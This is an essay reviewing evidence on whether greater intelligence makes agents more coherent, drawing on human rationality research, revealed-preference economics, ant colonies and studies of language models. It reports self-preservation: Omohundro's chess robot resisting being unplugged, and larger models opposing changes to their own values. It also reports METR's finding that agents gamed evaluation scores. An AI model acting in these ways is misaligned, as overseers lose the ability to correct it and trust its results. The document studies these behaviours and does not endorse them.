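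Grace replies that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually wants, and not only on how an observer could describe its behavior. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple has a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it. Similarly, a twitching creature whose real preferences conflict has a reason to change, even though some utility function would fit its twitches.

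She also thinks we can guess roughly how such an agent would change. Suppose it sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen. It is much more likely to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. A fixed rate wastes less, so the agent becomes better at getting what it already roughly wanted.

This seems a good answer to Shah's objection, but it leaves the strength of the pressure unknown. Grace observes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that advanced AI would face "non-zero pressure" to become more coherent. How far a particular system has moved towards coherence has to be measured, and researchers have begun trying to do this with language models.

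Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also questions whether advanced AI will pursue goals this consistently. Real machines have limited computing power, so they can only approximate such consistency, and some may not come close. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without any tendency to become more coherent, unless some of its rules led it to examine and change itself. Buyers might even prefer such a robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who look for unforeseen ways to help the company.

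Self-repair could also fail. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that most repairs would go better than this.

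### What coherence would deliver

Even if the pressure were strong enough to make a machine perfectly coherent, we couldn't tell from its coherence what it preferred. None of the four axioms is about life, suffering or any other particular outcome. If we reverse every preference of a coherent agent, the new agent also satisfies all four axioms, and its utility function is the old one multiplied by −1. So for any coherent agent that prefers a living planet to a lifeless one, there could be an equally coherent agent that prefers the lifeless one.

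Becoming more coherent doesn't tend to improve an agent's goals either. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to protect its utility function, because a changed version of itself would pursue something else. A machine that loved books, for example, would guard against any change that might make it want to burn them. He also doesn't expect rationality to make machines harmless. In his 2013 essay, he describes a perfectly rational chess robot that would resist anyone trying to unplug it, and he concludes that designers must build concern for others into a machine's goals.

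Grace similarly expects an agent that becomes coherent to end up with goals close to its original ones, but with less internal conflict. She thinks this makes it slightly more dangerous, because an agent that no longer works against itself pursues its goals more effectively, whatever they are. A machine might treat a hectare of forest as worth ten computers on some days and fifteen on others. If it settled on twelve, it would stop wasting effort clearing land one day and replanting it the next, but it would also clear forest wherever a hectare had room for more than twelve computers.

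## What people and animals show

Psychologists have spent decades measuring whether people who score well on intelligence tests also avoid errors of judgement and choice. They report the link as a correlation, which is 0 if two scores have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, which is 9 percent for a correlation of .30. If greater intelligence brings rationality in people, these correlations should be well above zero for most kinds of decision. Studies have found correlations that high for some kinds of decision but not for others.

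### Errors that ability doesn't prevent

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and his collaborator Richard West did much of the work on this question. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they reported seven studies in which many well-known errors did not correlate with cognitive ability. The errors included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and framing, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently.

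Cognitive ability also made no difference to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. It didn't make people less prone to the certainty effect either. For example, someone might pay far more to raise the chance of winning a prize from 99 to 100 percent than from 50 to 51 percent, although both changes increase expected utility by the same amount.

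In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people were better at avoiding some other errors. One was matching probabilities, like the agent that guessed red on 80 percent of trials when it should always have guessed red. Another was denominator neglect, such as preferring a bag with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a bag with 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports only modest correlations on tasks like these, from .20 to .35, so intelligence accounts for 4 to 12 percent of the differences between people.

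Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments in a way that favors one's own opinion, is almost unrelated to intelligence. Stanovich and two colleagues (2013) describe a task in which people tended to give more arguments for their own position than against it. The more intelligent participants were just as one-sided as the others.

Much of this evidence comes from university students, most of whom do well on tests. Their similar scores could hide a real link between intelligence and these errors. The studies show that more able students can make these errors as often as their less able classmates, but not that intelligence makes no difference across the whole population.

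### Noticing that a rule applies

Stanovich and West also proposed a framework for predicting which errors ability will prevent. To avoid an error, a person has to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back the tempting answer long enough to work out the right one. Ability helps people learn rules and carry out the reasoning, but it helps much less when they haven't noticed anything to correct.

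The best-known example concerns a fictional woman called Linda, whose description fits the stereotype of a feminist activist. Participants decide whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Experimenters can run this test in two ways. They can show each person both statements, which gives anyone who compares them a chance to spot the problem. Or they can ask one group how likely it is that Linda is a bank teller, and a different group how likely it is that she is a feminist bank teller. The second group may give higher estimates on average, but nobody sees both statements, so nothing prompts anyone to apply the rule. In split designs like this, the error is largely independent of intelligence. Most decisions outside the laboratory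 are probably closer to the split version, because nobody lays out the alternatives and asks us to check them for consistency.

Stanovich therefore separates the capacity to reason from the disposition to use it. People taking an intelligence test know that the problems need careful thought, so the test measures how well they reason when prompted, but not how often they stop to reason without being prompted. Stanovich coined "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. For example, an accountant might tell every client to ignore money they can't get back, then keep her own failing restaurant open because of what she has already put into it.

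A question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles, separates intelligence from rationality fairly well. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Almost any adult can do this sum, and the difficulty is doubting the first answer enough to check it.

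In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that scores on this test helped predict who would make other reasoning errors, even after accounting for intelligence. They think the test picks up a tendency to settle for the first answer that comes to mind, which intelligence tests miss.

How much the disposition matters is uncertain. When researchers measured it with questionnaires about thinking habits, it explained only another 3 percent of the differences in rationality after allowing for scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The bat-and-ball puzzle gives a stronger result, perhaps because people are poor judges of their own habits. But scores on such puzzles also correlate with general ability, so they don't measure disposition alone.

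Able people sometimes have the right rule ready at once, possibly because they have used it so often, and don't need to correct a hasty first answer. Thompson and colleagues (2018) gave 224 people problems in which a stereotype pointed one way and the statistics pointed the other. They asked for answers based sometimes on the stereotype and sometimes on the statistics, and gave half the participants a strict deadline. When the two conflicted, the more able participants did better at answering from the statistics than from the stereotype, and the less able did the reverse. The deadline didn't change this pattern.

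### A stronger link between latent factors

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a closer connection. They tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta. Only about half had any college education, so abilities probably varied more than in a typical student sample. The participants took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality:

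- Seven problems like the one about Linda. The average participant got 2.3 right.
- Problems that set a stereotype against a base rate, meaning how common something is in a group. For example, someone picks a person at random from 996 women and 4 men, and the description sounds like a man. Participants chose the likelier sex correctly on 37 percent of such problems.
- Ten card problems. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Participants had to pick the two cards that could prove the rule false, which are the A and the 7. Many people pick the 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. The average score was 0.7 out of 10.
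- Problems about diagnosis, such as how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after a positive test.

The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was .54, so they shared 29 percent of their variation. This is a correlation between latent factors, which are statistical estimates of what several tests have in common. It tends to be higher than the correlation between two individual scores, because any one score depends partly on lucky guesses and lapses of attention, and this noise hides some of the link. If noise were the only complication, the two figures would be related like this:

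observed correlation = latent correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a test has less noise. The stereotype problems had a reliability of only .46, while a standard test of reasoning with patterns had .81. With a latent correlation of .54, the formula gives .54 × √(.46 × .81), or about .33, which matches the actual correlation between the two tests. The formula simplifies, because a latent factor also leaves out any skill that only one of the tests requires. The latent correlation therefore better shows how two general abilities are related, but it overstates how well intelligence predicts what someone will do on a particular problem.

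The link could be stronger still. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of .695 between a short test of verbal ability and a much broader, 20-part rationality test. In *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, Dolan (2025) reported for the news site PsyPost on a twin study by Timothy Bates. It found rationality and intelligence so closely tied that irrationality might be little more than another measure of low intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues disagree with that last claim. When they set the correlation between rationality and intelligence in their model to 1, the model fitted the data significantly worse. Their rationality tests also still had something in common after they removed the influence of general intelligence.

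These results conflict less with those of Stanovich and West than they first appear to. Burgoyne and colleagues showed participants both statements about Linda side by side, and gave them the base rate and the stereotype in the same problem, so an able person had a chance to notice the conflict. Their results on attention also fit with Stanovich and West's. They measured how well people could hold back an automatic response, for example by looking away from a flashing asterisk. Differences in this skill explained a significant part of the link between rationality and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and accounting for them reduced the correlation from .56 to .32.

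But their rationality factor mostly reflects reasoning about probability, which is narrower than its name suggests. It accounted for 74 percent of the differences on the Linda problems but only 11 percent on the card problems. They had to leave out the diagnosis problems because people who did better on the other tests did worse on these. Scores on the pattern test, for example, had a correlation of .32 with the size of the error.

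One possible explanation is that the textbook answer is wrong. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, examined the principle that people follow a rule more closely the better they understand it. If the best reasoners depart from a rule, that principle gives us some reason to doubt the rule.

Here, however, the rule is only arithmetic. Suppose 1 percent of people have skin cancer, and the test gives the right result 99.5 percent of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Out of 20,000 people, 200 have cancer and 199 of them test positive. Of the 19,800 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 199 of the 298 positive results are correct, or about 67 percent. Someone who trusts the test completely and answers 99.5 percent is wrong by about 33 percentage points, while someone who guesses 50 percent is wrong by only about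 17. Greater ability went with worse answers, perhaps because more of the able participants understood the test's accuracy well enough to be misled by it.

### The choices of Dutch households

These tests all have answers the experimenters regard as correct. Economists can instead check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, which is close to coherence, without deciding what the person ought to want. They do this with revealed preference, the idea that people show what they prefer by what they buy.

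Suppose a shopper buys 4 coffees at €2 each and 1 tea at €1, spending €9. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 1 coffee and 4 teas, again for €9. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for €6, so she seems to prefer the basket with more coffee in the first week and the one with more tea in the second. If her tastes haven't changed and she always prefers more to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

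Economists can also measure how serious the inconsistency is. If her weekly budget had been slightly less than €6, she couldn't have afforded the other basket, and her choices wouldn't have conflicted. Her consistency score is therefore 6/9, or 0.67. A score of 1 would mean her choices didn't conflict.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues applied this test to 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, and the computer picked one account at random to pay out. The exchange rate between blue and red points changed every round. In one round, for example, a participant could choose 100 blue points, 50 red points or a mixture such as 50 blue and 25 red, gaining two blue points for each red point given up.

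Choi and colleagues found that participants' consistency scores averaged 0.881, compared with an expected average of 0.659 for a computer choosing at random. Twenty-three percent of participants were perfectly consistent. Participants with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than the young.

Consistency was only weakly linked to ability. Among the 467 people who had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of .193 between test scores and consistency, so scores accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in it. The participants did not take a full intelligence test, so the link with intelligence could be stronger.

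Consistency seems to matter outside the experiment. Among households with similar incomes and education, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The link remained after the economists accounted for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and past income, though this doesn't prove that consistency made these households richer.

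A consistent person can still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect consistency score. But when the exchange rate favors red, that person could get more points by choosing red, with the same chance of being paid. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so a sensible person should make the same choice when the colors are swapped. When Choi and colleagues added this requirement, the average score fell to 0.733.

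### Ants, jays and people

Stanovich argues that other animals often satisfy the axioms of choice better than people do, because the axioms are easier for a simple mind to satisfy. If so, greater intelligence does not always make choices more coherent.

He gives several reasons. People take in more of the context. A guest may take a biscuit when there are two on the plate but not when there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last. She seems to have reversed her preference between a biscuit and nothing, whereas a hungry pigeon would eat the biscuit either way. People also care about what their choices symbolize. A man may refuse to sell his late father's watch for €500, even though he would never pay €500 for one like it. And people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes may buy a packet in the morning and throw it away at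 night.

Not all of this is irrational. The guest is consistent if we count "taking the last biscuit" as a different outcome from "taking a biscuit". The smoker is closer to an agent with circular preferences, because he pays for something and then destroys it. He has more ways to be in conflict with himself because his mind is more complex.

But simpler animals aren't reliably consistent either. Suppose an animal is choosing between two kinds of food, each better than the other in some way. Adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them shouldn't change which of the first two it prefers. Yet in experiments, honeybees and gray jays changed their preferences when researchers added another option. Shops can influence customers similarly by stocking an unattractive product.

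Edwards and Pratt (2009) tried this test on whole colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing between two nest sites. Neither site was clearly better overall, and adding a less attractive third site did not change the colonies' preference. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) later tested single ants as well, and these did change their preferences.

This is probably because the colony doesn't rely on any one ant to compare the sites. Most ants visit only one site. They recruit others to it more readily if it is good, and the colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one place. An ant that has never seen the third site can't be misled by it. So a group can choose more consistently than its members because of how it combines their judgements, without any member becoming more intelligent.

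This evidence concerns one kind of decision, which natural selection has had a very long time to shape, so it doesn't show that ant colonies make better decisions than people in general. A person with muddled preferences can still build a house, learn a trade and plan for winter in ways that no ant colony can, so an agent can be extremely capable without being especially coherent. An agent can also make some coherent choices without being especially capable, as ant colonies do.

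### How far the human evidence reaches

The human studies support a limited version of the coupling claim. More intelligent people tend to reason better, especially about probability and when they can see that a problem calls for reasoning, but there are many exceptions. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, in about the top 2 percent. If intelligence and rationality both follow a bell curve and their correlation is .54, about one in ten people with that IQ will be less rational than the average person. With a correlation of .30, it would be about one in four, and with .695, still about one in 38.

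Someone who is more rational than average may also still not be very rational. Participants in Burgoyne and colleagues' study solved, on average, fewer than one of the ten card problems, so someone could solve three times as many as the average and still get most of them wrong.

Among people, each extra standard deviation of intelligence comes with an average of .54 of a standard deviation more rationality, but this trend could level off or reverse well before an IQ of 250. If it held that far, a mind with that IQ would be 5.4 standard deviations more rational than the average person, and lapses would presumably be rare. Nobody has measured anything remotely like such a mind. An IQ score ranks someone against other people, and 250 would be far rarer than one in all the people who have ever lived.

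The trend may not carry over to a different kind of mind either. The correlation may exist partly because the same genes, or the same good teachers, improve both intelligence and rationality. Bates's twin study suggests that the two do share genetic roots. Similarly, cars with powerful engines probably tend to have good brakes because expensive cars are more likely to have both, but fitting a bigger engine to an old van doesn't improve its brakes.

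## What AI systems show

Researchers can test an AI system in ways they can't test a person, such as asking it the same question 30 times, comparing larger and smaller versions of the same design, and reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If intelligence brings instrumental rationality in machines, more capable systems should make more consistent choices and act more reliably on what they know. The studies so far support this only in some respects.

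### A survey of opinions

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, described a small survey, an early attempt to test the link, in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He doubted the common assumption that a superintelligent machine would pursue one goal single-mindedly. He noted that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" of shifting goals and self-sabotage. He proposed that behavior generally becomes less coherent as intelligence rises.

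Volunteers drew up a list of 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals would explain what each one does. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, human organizations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

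Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and it is weak evidence. It relies on the opinions of a few scientists who knew him. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken complicated behavior for aimless behavior. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

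Less coherent agents can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treated an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 40 percent coherently scores 40. Jakub, in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, similarly argues that we should ask how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is.

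### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They asked whether a model that fails tends to fail the same way every time or differently each time. To find out, they split its error into two parts:

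error = bias² + variance

Error here is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right answer. Bias measures consistent error as the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures scatter as the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and their average.

Suppose a machine should pour 100 ml of medicine, but pours 101 ml half the time and 107 ml the other half. Its average dose is 104 ml, so its bias is 4 and its squared bias is 16. Each dose is 3 ml from the average, so the variance is 9. The total error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, which is 25. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which here is 9/25, or 36 percent.

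Suppose an engineer then improves the machine so that it pours either 99 ml or 103 ml. Its average is 101 ml, its squared bias is 1, its variance is 4 and its total error is 5. The new machine is more accurate on average and less erratic. But its error-incoherence has risen to 4/5, or 80 percent, because the squared bias fell by a larger proportion than the variance. A higher percentage therefore doesn't mean a machine has become more erratic.

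Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models in the summer of 2025, running each question or task at least 30 times. These included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bugs in real software to fix, and questions about AI safety. They couldn't average multiple-choice answers as they could doses, so they applied the same split to the probabilities that a model gave to the options.

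These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The clearest pattern was that variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions.

Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same question that used more reasoning than the median with runs that used less. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run.

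Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may help a model correct its mistakes. When a model reasons for unusually long without being given a larger budget, its reasoning may have gone wrong.

The Qwen3 models have up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger versions made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Two other families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, showed broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence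 inconsistent, and consider the finding about long tasks their most robust.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but again their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

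Combining several answers reduces scatter. If a nurse mixed four independent doses from the improved machine and gave the patient a quarter of the mixture, the variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the total error from 5 to 2. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging rarely works for actions in the world, because many of them, such as clearing a forest, can't be undone and tried again.

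### Whether scattered errors are irrational

The paper, which came out of the AI company Anthropic's fellowship program, drew strong criticism for its use of the word "incoherent." A post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence ignores how large the error is. A model that almost never fails gets a high incoherence score if its failures are scattered, while a broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores zero.

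The post also argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. Gemma 3's fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. The post adds that the small models in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked skill, not because they consistently pursued a wrong goal.

The paper's team accepted some of this in a reply. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and they offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. A later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence".

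Thirty attempts at a science question don't test the kind of coherence relevant to money pumps. If the model's goal is to answer correctly, total error is a better guide to its instrumental rationality, and total error fell as models grew. The data in *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore give the coupling claim some support, even though the title suggests the opposite.

The split still helps predict what the remaining failures will look like. Hägele and colleagues think that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This offers optimists only limited comfort, since a single accident could be irreversible.

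Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. If an engineer sets the medicine machine to 150 ml by mistake, a perfectly precise machine will pour exactly 150 ml every time. Its variance is zero and its squared bias is 2,500, so more precision won't help the patient. They expect this kind of error to dominate when the training objective is wrong, because greater capability removes the other kinds.

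### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured something closer to coherence in the money-pump sense and found that it rose with capability. They tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each model two descriptions at a time and required it to choose the one it preferred. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

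The largest models' preferences were circular in less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, because models don't always answer the same way. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the function predicts the model will choose the first about 84 percent of the time. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

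In another experiment, the researchers asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire if they could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That suggests the utilities had some connection with the models' answers in other settings, but the models still often named an option they had apparently ranked lower.

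One finding fits poorly with the general trend. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take it as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting is also a standard example of inconsistency over time. In its simplest form,

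present value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay in months),

where *k* sets how impatient the agent is. If *k* is 0.1, $1,200 in three months is worth about $923 now, so the agent takes $1,000 immediately. If it must instead choose between $1,000 in 24 months and $1,200 in 27 months, the present values are $294 and $324, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 24 months have passed, it changes its mind and takes the $1,000. An agent that discounted the future by a constant percentage each month would not reverse its choice in this way. The researchers always offered an immediate sum as one option, so they didn't observe a model making such a reversal.

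The more coherent models didn't reliably have better values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values.

### How the question is put

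The method may make preferences look more orderly than they are. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so a model with no preference between two outcomes couldn't indicate that. Swapping the order of the options keeps position from favoring either outcome, but it can also hide a model's reliance on position. A model that always chose the first option would choose each outcome half the time, and the utility function would represent it as indifferent.

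*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. It also cites Gu and colleagues, who found that models' stated preferences differ substantially from those their choices reveal.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a more recent paper, compares language models' answers to about 150,000 queries with a large body of human survey data. It reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, which favors the view that their values are stable, but it also holds that no single fixed set of scores can describe a model's values accurately.

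Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, retested Mazeika and colleagues' claim on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They argued that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. So they wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original statements, from the least attractive to the most. In an invented example, the versions might range from a river where a few fish survive to one clean enough to drink from.

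The researchers compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that chooses the fourth version of the river over a new library 40 percent of the time should choose the cleaner fifth version at least as often. A model passed a comparison only if its preference for the river did not fall at any step from the first version to the seventh.

Models passed 59.5 percent of these comparisons on average. The table gives the percentages for six models tested both with and without written reasoning.

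| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, passed 60 percent of its comparisons, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that Mini may have gained from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but they didn't test this.

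Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table. It helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model so much that it did better than the full version did without reasoning. This resembles the evidence on humans, who make fewer errors when prompted to stop and think.

The models seemed to understand which versions were better. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to choose directly between two versions of the same statement, they preferred the better one about 97 percent of the time. They went wrong when weighing those versions against something else, but most of the failures were probably small dips in a generally rising line. The average score was 0.932, where 1 means the results fit a line that never reverses direction.

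The test can also be too generous, because a model passes if its preference doesn't change at all. Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but with reasoning on, only 58 percent of its comparisons showed a statistically clear trend, the lowest figure for any model. An unchanging preference is coherent if the model prefers rivers so strongly that it would choose even a dirty one over the library. It would also appear if the model didn't take into account how clean the river was. Opus 4.6 may have had another advantage because the researchers used it to write the versions, although people and another model checked them.

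With reasoning on, models passed an average of 89 percent of comparisons about life and species, but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Opus 4.6 passed every comparison about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training text contains more disagreement about freedom and religion than about the value of living things. The high scores on life and species are mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will protect the biosphere. But the test measures consistency, so a high score doesn't show how much a model would sacrifice to protect a species, or whether it would act on its stated preference.

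Both studies' findings can be true, because a model could have almost no circular preferences among 500 fixed statements and still respond erratically when someone rewords them. Together, the studies suggest that greater capability removes some kinds of incoherence, but that making a model larger does not reliably remove the rest.

### Knowing and not doing

A model might also work out the best action and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using a simple game. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons, which give different rewards on average. Pressing only the best button found so far risks missing a better one, while trying new buttons uses up presses.

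Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In 87 percent of cases, the models reasoned correctly about what to do. But in 64 percent of those cases, they still chose the "greedy" action, pressing the button that had given the best rewards so far.

As a result, they explored too little. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. A player who tries 6.5 of ten buttons, with no hint about which is best, will miss the best one about 35 percent of the time.

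On the last press, the player should be greedy and choose the button that looks best, because there is no time left to use new information. But the models stopped exploring too early, trying few new buttons after the first ten presses, when they still had 40 left.

The largest model was less prone than the smallest to a different fault, copying a button that appeared many times in the record of earlier presses even if its rewards were low. The smallest model did this in up to 96 percent of cases and the largest in only 14 percent, but the largest was still greedy. Similarly, more able people avoid some errors of judgement but are just as prone to others.

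Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap between knowing and doing by training the models with rewards for the results of their actions. The models then explored more, though still less than they should have. They were small even by 2025 standards, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to today's leading systems. The experiment still shows that a model can reason soundly without acting on its reasoning, and that developers can reduce the problem by training directly for good decisions.

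Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap in leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal. For example, a model might estimate a parcel's weight accurately when that is its only task, but guess carelessly when it has to load a whole van. It would then fail at loading despite having the necessary skill. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

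*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may consistently fail at a goal it is pursuing because it lacks a capability, which can make it hard to tell whether it is trying. The researchers therefore tested their agent's basic abilities first, then changed its surroundings. The agent coped well when the changes left the task equally difficult, and it could handle instrumental goals. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behavior.

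### Reliability on long tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than that.

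*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the same model's horizon at 80 percent success was only about 3 hours. So the model completes half of the tasks that take a person two working days, but still fails at one in five tasks that take about 3 hours.

People would want a success rate far above 80 percent before trusting a machine with the biosphere. The model's odds of success are 1 to 1 (50 percent) on tasks that take a person about 16 hours, and 4 to 1 (80 percent) on tasks that take about 3 hours. If the odds kept improving at that rate as tasks got shorter, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from two approximate figures, one of which is a minimum, so the real length could be quite different.

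Time horizons measure capability and rationality together. A model may fail a long task because it doesn't know enough chemistry, chooses a poor plan, or loses track of a good one. Only the last two are clearly failures of instrumental rationality. Still, a model can't succeed at many long tasks without choosing its actions fairly well, so long horizons are some evidence for the coupling claim, but not evidence that lapses have become rare.

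### Agents that pursued the score

Capable agents can also do unwanted things without reasoning badly. In August 2026, METR reported that capable agents had tried to score well on an evaluation in ways their developer did not want. Developers use scores as a stand-in for something else, such as skill at a task, but an agent may pursue a high score in ways that have little to do with that skill.

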